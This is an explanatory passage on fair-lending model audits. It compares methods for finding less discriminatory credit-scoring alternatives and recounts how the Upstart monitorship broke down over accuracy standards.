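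Coston and colleagues corrected for missing outcomes in a test on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded about 45% of the applications, so nobody knew whether the other applicants would have repaid. The researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults for everyone, hid the outcomes of the unfunded applications, and trained models to predict them. Using these predictions to search for the least disparate model narrowed the gap between applicants from disadvantaged regions and others, with a similar AUC. Measuring only funded applicants made the gaps look smaller than they were, so a lender that checks only its own borrowers could conclude that it has little disparity left to remove.

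Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, object that Coston and colleagues' method returns a random mixture of models. A lender couldn't realistically use such a mixture, because a rejected applicant could keep applying until the draw picked a model that approved them. Gillis and colleagues instead look for a single linear classifier and hold it to a stricter performance standard, under which neither its false positive rate nor its false negative rate (the share of would-be repayers the lender rejects) may exceed the existing model's. A cap on total errors would let an alternative model swap one kind of error for the other, which can reduce a lender's profit even when accuracy stays the same.

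The method counts actual classification errors instead of using a smooth approximation. A solver searches the possible classifiers and discards whole families of them once it can prove that none has a smaller gap than the best found so far. If it finishes, it returns either the least disparate linear classifier that meets both conditions or a proof that no linear classifier meets them. If it runs out of time, it returns the best model found and a lower bound on the gap. An auditor can use the model to show that a lender had an alternative, and the lender can cite the bound to argue otherwise. The proof covers only linear models on the audited data.

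Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on the German Credit and Adult datasets and on credit records from the scoring company FICO. They trained each existing model on 60% of the data, searched for an alternative on another 20%, and tested both on the rest. The search found a linear model with a smaller gap in false negative rates every time, although on German Credit the model sometimes had to exceed the permitted false positive rate slightly. The FICO result for a logistic regression, comparing applicants with short credit files to others, is typical.

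| | Gap | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, audit data | 13.9 points | 52.3% | 9.6% |
| Alternative, audit data | 3.3 points | 50.9% | 8.6% |
| Existing model, test data | 10.2 points | 51.2% | 11.6% |
| Alternative, test data | 2.3 points | 52.1% | 12.6% |

The alternative was better in every respect on the audit data. On the test data, it kept most of the reduction in disparity but had slightly higher error rates of both kinds. In 15 of the 18 audits, the alternative still had a smaller disparity than the existing model on test data, but across all 18, only two alternatives kept both error rates at or below the existing model's. On German Credit, where each audit used about 200 people, one alternative raised the false positive rate from 34% to 62%.

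The likely cause is that the solver fitted the alternative to the audit data, while the existing model was trained on data from other people. If the existing model were the most accurate possible for its trade-off between the two errors, no change could narrow the gap without raising one of them. An audit under this standard can therefore succeed only when the existing model is suboptimal or the alternative has fitted noise. An accuracy guarantee, like a disparity target, needs a margin and a check on fresh data.

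### Setting an exchange rate

Rothblum and Yona fix neither quantity. They rule out a classifier if some alternative narrows its gap by enough to justify the accuracy lost. Let a be the alternative's extra loss and w the weight on accuracy relative to fairness. The alternative disqualifies the existing classifier if

reduction in gap > f(a, w),

where f converts a loss of accuracy into units of disparity. They measure the gap in the direction in which the existing classifier is unfair. Otherwise, two equally accurate classifiers that favoured opposite groups could both survive, because neither would have a smaller absolute gap than the other.

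For probability scores and squared error, they propose

f(a, w) = √(2wa/η),

where η is the share of the population that belongs to a given group and has a positive label, taken for whichever group has the smaller share. They chose this conversion so that the most accurate predictor is never disqualified at w = 1. In their Adult example, a developer can cut the gap in average scores between men and women with positive labels from 0.11 to 0.051, while squared error rises from 0.149 to 0.150. With η at about 0.03, the second classifier disqualifies the first only if w is below 0.05. Rothblum and Yona conclude that the developer should switch only if fairness matters 20 times as much as accuracy.

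That conclusion depends heavily on the conversion formula. The switch more than halves the gap and raises the loss by only 0.7%, so an accuracy guarantee with γ = 1% would select the second classifier. A weight of 1 marks the level at which the most accurate predictor is always safe, not the level at which people value the two goals equally in the ordinary sense. A regulator that set w = 1 because it sounded neutral would in effect be choosing accuracy.

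The formula also does not carry over to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender knows only which group each applicant belongs to, and the base rates are 49% and 51%. The most accurate rule rejects everyone in the first group and approves everyone in the second, creating a 100-point gap in approval rates. Deciding every application by coin toss removes the gap and lowers accuracy from 51% to 50%. Rothblum and Yona prove that no reasonable conversion can protect the most accurate classifier in every case like this.

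Their rule has an advantage over both guarantees because a firm gives up a lot of accuracy only when doing so reduces disparity a lot. But nobody knows in advance how accurate the resulting classifier will be or how much disparity will remain. Every classifier the rule allows could be much less accurate than the most accurate one available.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public dispute over an accuracy guarantee concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess personal loans for banks and investors. Its model's inputs include applicants' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged borrowers more if they had attended colleges serving mainly minority students, which Upstart disputed.

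On 1 December 2020, Upstart signed an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. The agreement appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor that could choose its own tests (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that the average was the same for colleges serving mainly one minority group as for the rest.

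The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), covers the search for an alternative model. Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, sex or age. But the ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to white applicants' was below the monitor's 90% threshold for looking further, so the monitor trained many versions of the model with different combinations of inputs and settings.

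Relman Colfax, the monitor, used Upstart's own error measure, which covers both defaults and early repayments, to judge whether an alternative model performed well enough. It split the loan data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, on a scale that Upstart keeps confidential. If Upstart repeated this with new data, the average would fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted this range when it deployed its model, so an alternative whose average error was up to 10 points higher would serve the business equally well.

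Two alternatives stood out.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Their annual rate of return | 0.45 points less | 1.27 points less |

Model 2 improved approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants and predicted defaults as well as the existing model. Model 4 brought every group's approval ratio to at least 90%, but it missed more borrowers who would default, and its error was outside the 10-point range. The public report omits the exact approval ratios, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap Model 2 would have closed.

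The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which puts any alternative that disagrees with it at a disadvantage. Upstart's interests also conflict with its partners'. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so by these figures either alternative would have raised its direct income, while its partners would have borne the losses.

Relman Colfax also checked whether a difference in error persists over time. It trained a simplified baseline and a less disparate alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on held-out loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where the alternative did better on two of five subsets. This suggests that the 8.9-point difference may have had little practical meaning. The evidence is limited because Relman Colfax had used data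 from up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove and could see outcomes only for approved applicants.

Upstart had already replaced the model by the time the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax wrote that it would probably have recommended Model 2, and asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), explains that the parties then spent more than a year failing to agree on the performance standard.

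Upstart wanted to test both models on the same loans and measure the difference between them directly. It argued that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible, and that the monitor's range would compromise that accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. If a firm requires an alternative to match the existing model exactly, it will rarely adopt one, and elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing".

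Upstart had the better statistical method. Two models tested on the same loans tend to do well or badly together, so the difference between them is much less uncertain than either model's own error. But a precise measurement of the difference doesn't show whether it matters. The monitor's rule also has a serious weakness here, because the loss it permits depends on the amount of data. Relman Colfax acknowledged that its range would shrink from 10 points to about 5 with 15 test results instead of five. Model 2 would have passed with either range.

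In the worked example, the lender's measured accuracy has a standard error of about one point with 2,000 test cases. The monitor's rule would let the lender lose that much accuracy, which is enough to bring the gap below 3 points. With 200,000 test cases, the standard error falls to 0.1 points and the smallest gap the lender can reach within the permitted loss rises to 18 points, even though its business needs are the same. Upstart's approach has the opposite fault, since with enough data it would reject an alternative over a trivial loss of accuracy.

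A fixed limit, stated in money or defaults, would avoid both problems. The reports give some evidence of where Upstart might have set one. Upstart usually updated its model only if the new version reduced error by at least one point, because a smaller improvement wasn't worth the change. By that standard, Model 2's 4.8 points mattered. But Relman Colfax, like some of Black and colleagues' interviewees, thought a firm would struggle to justify rejecting a less disparate model over a loss of accuracy it tolerates elsewhere.

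Upstart adopted almost all the monitor's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 90%. It also developed its own search method, but planned to use it to narrow approval gaps only when the ratio falls below 80%. Upstart said in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) that its measures achieve the same fairness objectives as the monitor's, but Relman Colfax did not verify this. The release describes the dispute as being over a particular model, but Model 2 was out of date by then, and the final report makes clear that the parties disagreed about the standard.

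Upstart also proposed a separate lending programme that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. US credit law explicitly permits such programmes. The monitor and the two advocacy groups decided not to collaborate on Upstart's programme.

### Who has to look for an alternative?

The person suing in a US disparate impact case normally has to find a less discriminatory alternative, which is very difficult for a lending model. The lender holds the model, the training data and the computing resources, and it usually treats the model as a trade secret. Gillis and colleagues cite *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 article by Emily Black, Logan Koepke and others, which argues that the firm deploying a model should have to search for alternatives because it is much better placed to do so. Equally accurate models often differ in disparity, so a firm that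 has never searched can't credibly claim that its disparity is unavoidable.

US regulators were moving towards this view before they retreated from disparate impact. Relman Colfax quotes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau official who in 2023 called rigorous searches a critical part of fair lending compliance. Gillis and colleagues report that regulators believed lenders had a duty to search.

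The argument for requiring the firm to search is strong, because its search is cheap compared with a lawsuit in which an outsider has to reconstruct the model. The stopping rule that Hays and colleagues proposed reasonably answers the objection that a search could go on forever. But a duty to search would achieve little without a rule about how much accuracy the firm must be willing to lose. Under a no-loss standard, a lender could search thoroughly, report honestly and change nothing. In 2024, Upstart, the two advocacy groups and the monitor jointly asked regulators to say when a lender should adopt an alternative that performs slightly worse.
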